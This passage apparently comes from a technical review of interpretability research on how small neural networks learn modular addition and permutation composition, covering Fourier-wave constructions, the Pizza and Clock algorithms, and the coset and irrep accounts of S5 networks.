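1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½cos(2wb + 2ψ) + cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a−b) + φ − ψ).

Only the fourth of these five terms depends on a + b. Multiplied by the output weight, it contributes ½cos(w(a+b−c) + φ + ψ − χ) to the logit, along with a second wave. If χ = φ + ψ, the phases cancel and every neuron with this frequency contributes the same wave, ½cos(w(a+b−c)). The unwanted terms keep their phases, so if φ and ψ vary randomly from neuron to neuron, those terms mostly cancel when summed over the neurons.

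Gromov's construction uses every frequency. For p = 59, the 29 waves add up to 29 at the correct answer and to −½ at every other one. The margin is 29.5, or slightly more than 1 per wave, while frequencies 1, 4 and 16 give 0.37 per wave. Using all the frequencies therefore gives the largest margin for a given total height of the waves, but the network needs enough neurons at each frequency for the unwanted terms to cancel.

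The algebra proves that such weights can add, more accurately as the hidden layer gets wider, but whether training finds them has to be measured. In Gromov's trained networks the weights were periodic, and φ + ψ − χ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks also needed fewer neurons than the construction with random phases, because training produced phases that cancel better. Yip and colleagues consider this insufficient evidence that the networks follow the formula, saying that Gromov showed only that each neuron's weights roughly follow one frequency. This overlooks his measurements of the phases, but neither measurement tests whether the network depends on the waves. *Assign and Add* (2026), a later study, offers a little more support, reporting a near-perfect match between one neuron of a trained model and the wave that Gromov's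 construction predicts at frequency 11.

If the network treats a and b identically, so that φ = ψ, the unwanted terms in 2a and 2b don't cancel, because their phase is 2φ and the output phase has to be 2φ too. With all frequencies present, the logits have a full peak at a + b and two half-height peaks at 2a and 2b. For 40 + 30 modulo 59, these false peaks are at 21 and 1. The correct answer still has the largest logit, but with half the margin. He et al. studied networks of this type and describe what they compute as a "flawed indicator function". BIMT's networks on the group tasks have separate weights for the two inputs, so their neurons can have different phases for a and b and avoid the false peaks.

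### What changes with ReLU

Gromov's algebra doesn't apply exactly to ReLU neurons, because they don't square their inputs. Yip and colleagues explained what these neurons do instead in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They fixed the attention so that a and b always got equal weight, which left the multiplication to the 512 ReLU neurons. Such a network is close to a multilayer perceptron that treats its two inputs identically.

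The sum of the two input waves can be written as a product:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

The second factor contains a + b, but at half the required angle. ReLU doubles the angle. When it cuts off the negative half of a cosine, the remaining bumps are themselves a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½cos x + (2/3π)cos 2x − …

The third term has twice the original angle, so it contains w(a+b) + 2φ. An output weight of cos(wc + 2φ) picks out this term once the network averages over many neurons whose phases are spread around the circle. In the limit of infinitely many neurons the sum becomes an integral over φ from −π to π:

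∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(w(a+b−c)).

A real network approximates this integral with a finite number of rectangles, one per neuron. Each neuron's phase determines its rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. The measurements fit this account well. Each neuron had one main frequency, its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and at frequency 12 the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues confirmed their results on another 150 transformers. They also proved limits on the approximation error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. These proofs apply to particular trained networks and don't predict what training will produce.

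The product leaves a factor of |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which weakens the wave when the angles wa and wb are nearly half a turn apart. Modulo 59, this factor can fall to 0.027. The networks compensate with weaker secondary waves at twice each key frequency. The factor's dependence on a − b distinguishes the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

ReLU also seems to change the shape of the waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained multilayer perceptrons with 256 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, with separate weights for a and b. The input weights were nearly square waves, staying close to one positive or one negative value except around changes of sign. The phases still obeyed Gromov's rule that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. A square wave's Fourier transform has a peak at its main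 frequency and weaker peaks at odd multiples of it, so several peaks in a neuron's spectrum don't necessarily mean that the neuron carries several independent frequencies.

Swaroop then built networks from ideal waves with random phases, to compare the two shapes directly:

| Hidden neurons | Squaring, cosine inputs | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% | 19.4% |
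| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

The output weights were cosines in all three. With ReLU, square waves did better than cosines at each of these widths, which may be why training produces square waves. ReLU also needed many more neurons than squaring to reach the same accuracy, because more unwanted terms have to cancel. Training can find better phases than the random ones used here, but a network with only a few active ReLU neurons has few neurons over which to average out the unwanted terms.

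In another test, Swaroop replaced all the weights of trained networks with ideal waves, keeping only their main frequencies and phases. Networks trained with 30 percent random labels had an accuracy of 0.4 percent on new pairs, but replacing their input weights with square waves and their output weights with cosines raised it to 95.8 percent. These networks had therefore encoded most of the algorithm, even though they failed on new pairs. For networks trained on clean labels, the cosine and square-wave replacements both scored above 99.9 percent, so the evidence for the shape of the weights has to come from the weights themselves rather than from accuracy alone.

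### How training arrives at waves

He and colleagues argue that training produces waves because frequencies compete within each neuron. A neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency. The one that starts out strongest, with its phases already close to the required relation, grows faster than the others and ends up as the only one left, so random initialization determines which frequency each neuron gets. The paper's main theorems concern neurons that square their inputs, but its experiments mostly use ReLU.

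He and colleagues analyze the weights in terms of waves from the start, whereas *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, raising b by 1 raises the answer by 1, so each row of the addition table is the same list of answers shifted by a different amount. Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their form under every such shift, changing only in phase. As a result, each frequency in a neuron's weights initially grows or shrinks independently of the others.

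The growth of a frequency is easiest to follow when its phases already match and it has the same strength x in all three sets of weights, those for a, for b and for the answer. Wang and colleagues' equations then reduce to

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. The first term grows with the square of x, because each set of weights learns in proportion to the product of the other two. If x starts above λ/C, the frequency grows faster and faster. If it starts below, weight decay removes it. Without weight decay, a frequency that starts out 20 percent stronger than another takes off in five-sixths of the time, by which point it dominates the neuron. The equations also push the phases towards χ = φ + ψ, the relation that Gromov's construction needs.

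This derivation assumes small initial weights and an activation function that is smooth and curved at zero. SiLU meets the second condition, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with GELU, another smooth activation function, networks trained without weight decay only memorized, those with a moderate amount generalized, and those with too much failed to learn.

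The initial weights matter less when the input favours some frequencies. A one-hot vector contains every frequency equally. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead tested an encoding of the numbers modulo 20 made of three cosines with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network's neurons squared their inputs. As the paper's theory predicts, they learned the frequencies in separate steps and formed groups, and the neurons in each group shared a frequency but had different phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single frequencies and matching phases on a generalized version of modular addition.

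Other theoretical work describes the best network rather than the one training reaches. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons and no biases. If such a network is wide enough and has the largest possible margin on the full table for a certain measure of weight size, each neuron has a single frequency and together the neurons use every frequency. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that even in this optimal network, only two-fifths of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity depends on a + b. The rest comes from terms in a − b, 2a and 2b, which must cancel at the output. Their own theorems cover ReLU networks, but only from specially constructed initial weights.

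Morwani and colleagues' theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 232 for p = 59. Width matters because a neuron can specialize only if others cover what it leaves out. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a single neuron on modular addition doesn't always lead to a single frequency. The proofs therefore don't guarantee single-frequency neurons in a network with few neurons, and they don't cover the length penalty.

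### How many frequencies networks use

The number of frequencies varies much more between kinds of network than between runs of the same kind:

| Network | Modulus | Frequencies used | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, weight decay (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 2–5 | 56 |
| Two-layer transformer, weight decay (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 3–5 | 56 |
| One-layer transformer, weight decay (Nanda and colleagues) | 53 | 3–4 | 26 |
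| One-layer transformer, dropout (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 5–9 | 56 |
| Recurrent network (Rangamani) | 113 | 6–8 | 56 |
| One hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons (Swaroop) | 97 | spread over the whole range | 48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons (He and colleagues) | 23 | 11 | 11 |

The modulus closest to 59 here is 53, where four of the five transformers used three frequencies and one used four. The transformers with the most frequencies were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step instead of shrinking the weights. Redundancy helps a network work with neurons missing, so it makes sense that these networks kept more frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also found waves in one-layer transformers that added four numbers, rather than two, modulo 31.

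The multilayer perceptrons in the table use far more frequencies than the transformers, probably because they have no shared embedding. Each of their neurons has its own weight for every number and can learn a frequency independently, so a wide layer ends up using every frequency. In a transformer, all neurons read the same embedding, and weight decay penalizes each additional circle in it. The length-penalized networks resemble transformers in this respect. A complete circle takes up two dimensions, so an embedding of 32 numbers has room for 16 of the 29 frequencies modulo 59, which is too few for Gromov's full solution.

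The share of the table used for training might also matter, since Liu and colleagues trained on 80 percent of it. One of Nanda and colleagues' transformers, trained on the same share, used only two frequencies, 38 and 41. With equal weights, these give a margin of about 0.15 modulo 113. A sum of cosines explained only 64 percent of the variation in its logits, compared with 95 percent in the main run, so something besides the two waves must have shaped the logits. But the transformer trained on 90 percent of the table used four frequencies, and a single run at each share can't establish a trend.

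Nanda and colleagues also tried replacing weight decay with an L1 penalty, at strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and none of the transformers generalized. They speculate that L1 concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm needs it spread over many. The penalties may also have been too strong. Liu and colleagues' networks did learn to add modulo 59 with L1 alone, but that result doesn't show whether they use a Fourier algorithm.

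## How do ordinarily trained networks compose permutations?

Networks trained to compose permutations in S₅ pick out features, such as whether a permutation is even or which object it puts first, and use them to rule out wrong answers. Chughtai and colleagues first concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues trained networks of the same design and concluded that the networks sort permutations into cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues described a circuit that accounts for both sets of observations, but they could confirm it in only about half of their networks.

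In this design, each of the two inputs has its own embedding, because the order of the inputs matters. The hidden layer has 128 ReLU neurons in the main S₅ experiments, and the output layer gives 120 logits. There is no nonlinear step between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so we can merge their weights. Each hidden neuron then comes down to three lists of 120 numbers: L(a) for the left input, R(b) for the right input and U(c) for the possible answers. It contributes

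U(c) · ReLU(L(a) + R(b))

to the logit of c. The dispute is about the pattern in these lists.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some irrep.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights contain ρ(c⁻¹) for each possible answer c, and the logit of c is the character
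   tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = χ(abc⁻¹).

When c is the correct answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so a faithful irrep gives c the highest score. For addition modulo p, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

A single irrep separates the correct answer from wrong ones much better here than a single frequency does in addition. The standard irrep of S₅ has four dimensions, and its character is the number of unmoved objects minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. The sign irrep isn't enough to identify the answer, since it gives the same score to all 60 permutations with the right sign, but it separates the correct answer from those one swap away. Adding the two characters with equal weights raises the correct answer's margin over the closest wrong answers from 2 to 3.

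Chughtai and colleagues found two irreps in their main network, the standard irrep and the sign irrep. The standard irrep has 16 matrix entries and the sign irrep has one, and these 17 functions made up nearly all of both embeddings and 94 percent of the output weights. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 carried the standard irrep, seven carried the sign irrep and two were always off. The two characters explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the hidden activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the loss from guessing (ln 120 ≈ 4.79).

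The evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices is weaker. Only 11 percent of the variation in the standard neurons came from ρ(ab), while 77 percent came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately and 12 percent fitted none of the three. In three further networks, the characters explained only 39, 59 and 60 percent of the variation in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues said this was because ReLU neurons can only multiply approximately, but they didn't show how the neurons multiply 4×4 matrices. They suggested a formula for multiplying entries of 0, 1 and −1, but it needs hidden neurons with biases, and the ones in their main network had none.

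They worked out the multiplication fully only for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Write s and t for the signs of a and b. Four neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st.

The minus signs come from the output weights, which are opposite for the two pairs of neurons.

The choice of irreps varied across 50 random seeds, but most networks used two, typically sign and standard. The other four-dimensional irrep (standard × sign) and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did. Chughtai and colleagues also varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons. The smaller networks often failed to generalize, but those that succeeded showed the same pattern. On addition modulo 113, networks of this design used 10 to 15 frequencies, while transformers used three or four, even though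 both kinds have embeddings.

### Sorting permutations into cosets

For the sign, Stander and colleagues found much the same neurons but described them differently. In their example, the neuron receives the sign of the left permutation minus the sign of the right one:

| Left input | Right input | L(a) | R(b) | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Even |
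| Odd | Odd | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Odd |

The neuron fires only if the product is odd, but it misses some odd products because ReLU turns both 0 (an even product) and −2 (an odd one) into 0. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in the −2 case, so the two together detect every odd product. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons. Wu and colleagues showed that two are enough if the output layer has biases that favour even permutations unless one of the neurons fires.

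The two accounts are compatible on the sign, since even and odd permutations are cosets and the sign is also a 1×1 matrix, but they differ over the other neurons. For most subgroups, the inputs' cosets don't determine the product's coset. Stander and colleagues found that the networks therefore use one subgroup for the left input and a different, related one for the right.

The main example uses the subgroup of permutations that leave object 1 in place for the left input a, and the subgroup that leaves object 5 in place for the right input b. L(a) is constant on right cosets of the first subgroup, so it depends only on i, the first symbol in the row for a. R(b) is constant on left cosets of the second subgroup, so it depends only on j, the place of object 5 in the row for b.

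| i or j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(a) for this i | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| R(b) for this j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(j − i), which is zero exactly when i = j. Applying b first puts object 5 in place j, and a then brings whatever is in place i to the front, so the product has 5 in front exactly when i = j. The 24 permutations with 5 in front are a right coset of the first subgroup and a left coset of the second.

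For example, a = 32145 has i = 3 and swaps the first and third places. With b = 12543, object 5 is in third place, the sum is 0, and the product is 52143. With b = 12354, object 5 is in fourth place, the sum is 2, and the product is 32154.

The neuron fires in the ten combinations where j > i, and in all of them 5 cannot be in front. It is silent in the five combinations where i = j and in the ten where j < i. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in those last ten. There are 25 ways to pair an object with a place, and ruling out the wrong pairs leaves only one possible row.

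To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how closely a function f on the group follows the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within a coset) / Var(f over the whole group),

with the sum running over all cosets of H. It is 0 if f is constant on every coset. Because it is a sum rather than an average, it can exceed 1 even when the cosets explain a good deal. One neuron had a value of 2.96 partway through training for a subgroup with six cosets, so on average about half of its variance remained within each coset. After another 30,000 steps, the value was below 0.00001.

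They calculated C_H for all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ and took the smallest value for each neuron. The search only makes sense if it excludes the subgroup containing just the identity, because its cosets have one element each and C_H is always 0. Across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, more than 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. The median network still answered everything correctly without the 42 neurons that followed cosets least closely.

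Chughtai and colleagues had also seen signs of cosets. In a two-dimensional map of their main network's embeddings, the clusters matched the cosets of a subgroup of 12 elements. The subgroup varied from run to run, and they weren't sure whether the clusters meant anything.

### Tests that any algorithm might pass

Stander and colleagues also tested five predictions of the coset account by changing trained networks, and all five held. Under this account, swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin the answers, because the left one contains right cosets and the right one left cosets. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should do no harm, because sums of zero stay at zero, but reversing only one should be disastrous. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then fire whenever its sum is not zero. Noise that pushes the sums up should hurt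 more than noise that pushes them down, because many sums have to stay near zero.

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 128 networks of the same kind trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks can't be sorting numbers into useful cosets.

| Change | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Addition mod 53: accuracy | Addition mod 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
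| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with mean +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The addition networks started from a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but every change had an effect in the same direction. Different test results could have refuted the coset account, but these are only weak evidence for it, since networks that use another algorithm also pass the tests.

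### Why the same weights fit both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest. They found no evidence that the embeddings store whole matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign irrep.

Their argument about the embeddings and output weights rests on the Fourier transform. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can contain only certain irreps, and for some subgroups there is only one once we subtract the function's mean:

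| Subgroup of S₅ | Elements | Cosets | Irreps besides the trivial one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 60 | 2 | Sign |
| Permutations that fix one object | 24 | 5 | Standard |
| Frobenius group F₂₀ | 20 | 6 | One five-dimensional irrep |
| Even permutations that fix one object | 12 | 10 | Sign, standard, standard × sign |
| Dihedral group D₁₀ | 10 | 12 | Sign, both five-dimensional irreps |

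The left weights in the example above are constant on five cosets and have a mean of zero, so they lie entirely in the standard irrep. As with a neuron that detects a single coset, their Fourier spectrum looks the same as that of an arbitrary mixture of the irrep's 16 matrix entries.

The logits are equally ambiguous. Suppose a network scores each answer c by the number of places in which c and ab have the same object, which is the number of cosets they share. This score equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves unmoved, which is the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus 1. Counting cosets and taking the trace of a matrix product would therefore rank the answers identically.

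The original values of the neurons are more informative than their spectrum. A random mixture of the 16 entries would generally take 120 different values, so the matrix account gives no reason to expect only five. Stander and colleagues also compared the output weights of different neurons. Neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while those for different subgroups of the same type were almost uncorrelated, though they often shared an irrep. The high correlation supports the coset account, but the low one is weaker evidence because different entries of the same matrix are uncorrelated too.

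But the coset account also doesn't explain why each circuit settled on a single irrep. A function that is constant on the cosets of D₁₀ could mix three irreps, yet the D₁₀ neurons contained just one of the five-dimensional irreps, and which one depended on the run. Stander and colleagues acknowledged this gap, but they took irreps to be incidental to what the circuit does because the neurons behaved the same way whichever one they contained.

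### A circuit that combines the accounts

Wu and colleagues found that the example neuron belongs to a set of 25 that work together, one for each combination of place p and object q. Their circuit is easiest to follow when its five numbers, x₁ to x₅, are all different. Let i now be the symbol in place p of the row for a, and j the place of object q in the row for b. The neuron for p and q receives xᵢ − xⱼ, and when it fires, it lowers the logits of all answers that have q in place p. The example neuron is the one for the first place and object 5, with the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

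Five neurons can lower the logit of a given answer, one for each place. For the correct answer, i = j in every place, so all five neurons receive zero and the logit doesn't change. For a wrong answer, i and j differ in at least two places. Across the five places, i and j each take every value from 1 to 5 once, so the five differences add up to zero. They aren't all zero, so at least one is positive, and the neuron for that place fires and lowers the wrong answer's logit. With the numbers above and output weights of −1, the correct answer's logit is always at least 2 higher than any other.

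The same circuit has a general form. Take a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep only permute among themselves, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. For the standard irrep of S₅, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For S₄ it has four, the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues recovered this tetrahedron from the weights of a trained network. With u and u′ running over the ρ-set and v a fixed vector, the logit of c is

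−Σ uᵀρ(c)u′ · ReLU(uᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)u′).

The products of v with the vectors in the set correspond to x₁ to x₅. Since ρ(a) only permutes the set, uᵀρ(a)v takes at most one value per vector and is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the matrix entries of a single irrep. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form, so the two earlier observations together describe what each embedding contributes to a neuron. They don't show how the neurons' input and output weights are related, or that all neurons in a circuit share the same v.

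On this account, the hidden layer compares pairs of numbers instead of multiplying matrices entry by entry. This could also explain why characters accounted for so little of the logits in some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks. Like the character, the circuit's logits depend on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, but they also depend on the numbers x₁ to x₅. If those numbers are evenly spaced, the standard character explains only 53 percent of the variation in the circuit's logits. Much of the variation that characters don't explain may therefore come from the algorithm and not from imprecise multiplication.

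The circuit also explains why the absolute value helps. The five differences for any answer add up to zero, so the positive ones make up half of their total absolute value. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the margin between the correct answer and each wrong one. When the loss is as small as 0.000002, doubling the margins roughly squares it, which accounts for most of the drop that Stander and colleagues measured.

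Networks learn the standard irrep more often than standard × sign, although the two have the same dimension and Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to be equally common. The circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for standard × sign, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. According to Wu and colleagues, the size of the smallest ρ-set is a better predictor than dimension of how often networks learn an irrep. By the same count, a standard circuit for S₄ needs at least 16 neurons.

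### Checking the circuit with a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove that a network is accurate. A program receives the trained weights and a label for each neuron that gives its irrep and vectors. It uses the labels to build an ideal network that follows the circuit exactly. The ideal network has the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program has to run it on only one pair. The program then calculates the largest possible difference between the real network's logits and the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must give the correct answer.

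The resulting figure can be too low but never too high, even if the labels are wrong. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs from S₅ would give the exact accuracy in 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for the proof. The time saved matters only because it shows that the explanation captures enough of the network's structure to make checking every case unnecessary.

Of 100 networks trained on S₅, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95 percent accuracy. The guarantee was near 100 percent for roughly half of the networks and zero for the other half, averaging 50.4 percent, although all the networks were about 100 percent accurate. A similar program based on cosets alone gave a guarantee of zero for every network. It used worst-case assumptions about everything the coset explanation does not specify, including how strongly a neuron fires when the product is outside the shared coset. Wu and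 colleagues caution that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so a guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against an explanation.

Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the networks departed from the circuit. In some, v varied from neuron to neuron. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as ReLU neurons approximate an integral in modular addition. The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent.

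The networks that departed from the circuit also had neurons that were constant on cosets and confined to a single irrep, so finding both properties in a network doesn't establish that it uses this circuit. A researcher also has to check that the neurons have the same v and that no pair of vectors is missing.

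## When do two networks run the same algorithm?

Two networks can match in their answers, in how they represent the inputs, in the operations that combine those inputs, or only in the overall plan behind the operations. The rest of the comparison needs names for these levels:

| Level | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The answer to every input | Both networks add perfectly modulo 59 |
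| Features | What the embeddings represent | Both place the numbers on circles |
| Steps | The operations that combine a and b | Both multiply waves |
| Procedure | The plan, however each network carries it out | Both combine several coarse clues until one answer stands out |

A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the next.

### Same answers, different features

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained with and without BIMT appear to compute the same function, since both reach 100 percent accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so the other logits may still differ.

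Networks with the same architecture can learn different features for the same task. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained small networks with only two embedding neurons, so each number modulo 17 became a point on a plane. The points formed a circle in some runs and a grid in others. A grid can support addition because the sums of its points also fall on a grid, where pairs with the same answer can land on the same spot. At the weight decay that produced the most circles, 18 of 100 runs formed one. Those runs averaged 60.4 percent accuracy on new pairs, compared with 46.7 percent for the rest. Most of these networks were far from perfect, so they don't necessarily compute the same function even though they were trained on the same task.

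Networks that do learn to add can differ greatly in how many frequencies they use. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that multilayer perceptrons with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned every available frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful, and they could not explain why. The length-penalized networks have both a trainable embedding and a second hidden layer.

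Some features only look different. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant modulo 59 can turn a wave of any frequency into one of any other, so a circle at frequency 3 and a circle at frequency 17 differ only in how their points are labelled. Plots can also mislead. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) classed only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers as circular, and saw lines and looping curves in some of the others. McCracken and colleagues repeated these plots with a Fourier transform beside each one and found that the looping curves came from plotting a wave of one frequency against a wave of another, so the 34 percent is a poor estimate of how many networks use circles.

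### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that learn the same circles can still combine them differently. Zhong and colleagues, two of whom also developed BIMT, trained transformers on 80 percent of the addition table modulo 59, as in the BIMT experiment. Model B has ordinary attention, while Model A always gives both inputs equal attention, which makes it close to a multilayer perceptron. Both models learned circles and add perfectly.

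Model B multiplies waves, like the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock. At one frequency, its logit for c is

Q_Clock = cos(w(a+b−c)), where w is again 2πk/p.

Model A uses another algorithm, the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

As in the ReLU networks of Yip and colleagues, a + b appears at half the required angle. All midpoints with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, but they can be on either side of the centre. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

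Absolute values remove the ambiguity between the two sides and double the angle, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin(w(a+b)).

The output weights combine these with the cosine and sine of wc, which gives

Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

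Two ReLU neurons make one absolute value, so eight are enough for a rough Pizza on one circle. Trained networks use more neurons than this. Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons used for a single circle in a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers. The second ReLU layer did nothing useful, and removing its nonlinearity slightly lowered the loss.

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet and a small error can change the answer. Model A's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the logit that the Pizza formula assigns to the correct answer for three pairs that all add up to 11:

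| Pair | a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 + 35 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 + 30 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 50 + 20 | 30 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The Clock formula gives 1 at every frequency for every pair. On the frequency-3 circle, the numbers 40 and 30 are 30/59 of a turn apart, almost exactly opposite each other, so the network has to rely on its other circles to add them.

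Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only chosen circles in the embeddings. With one circle left, Model A answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent by one count in the paper and 99.7 percent by another. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b, and three circles were enough for 100 percent.

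The formulas can also be compared directly with the logits. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. The Clock formula is wrong for Model A but still explains this much because both formulas contain the wave cos(w(a+b−c)). It would explain about 80 percent of the variance even if a network implemented Pizza perfectly. An explained variance of 75 percent is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

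### Telling the two apart

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measurements. The first, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the logit Q_abc responds to small changes in the embeddings E_a and E_b. It is the cosine similarity of the gradients ∂Q_abc/∂E_a and ∂Q_abc/∂E_b, averaged over a sample of triples (a, b, c). The Pizza uses only the sum E_a + E_b, so the two gradients are equal and their similarity is 1. In the Clock, one gradient points at the angle w(c−b) and the other at w(c−a), so their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

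Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b:

q = (mean standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

It is 0 if the difference a − b fully determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference does not affect that logit.

| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Pizza formula | 100% | 0 |
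| Model A | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Exact Clock formula | 0% | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because the exact Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero. A high value in a real network therefore reflects how the network departs from the Clock formula. Model B's correct logits did vary, but they varied with a + b, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to an imprecise final step.

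"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied the attention continuously between the two models. Low attention mostly produced Pizzas and high attention mostly Clocks, with a clear transition that came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Design didn't fully determine which algorithm a network learned, though. After several tries, a transformer with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 learned a Pizza, with a symmetricity of 99.5 percent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

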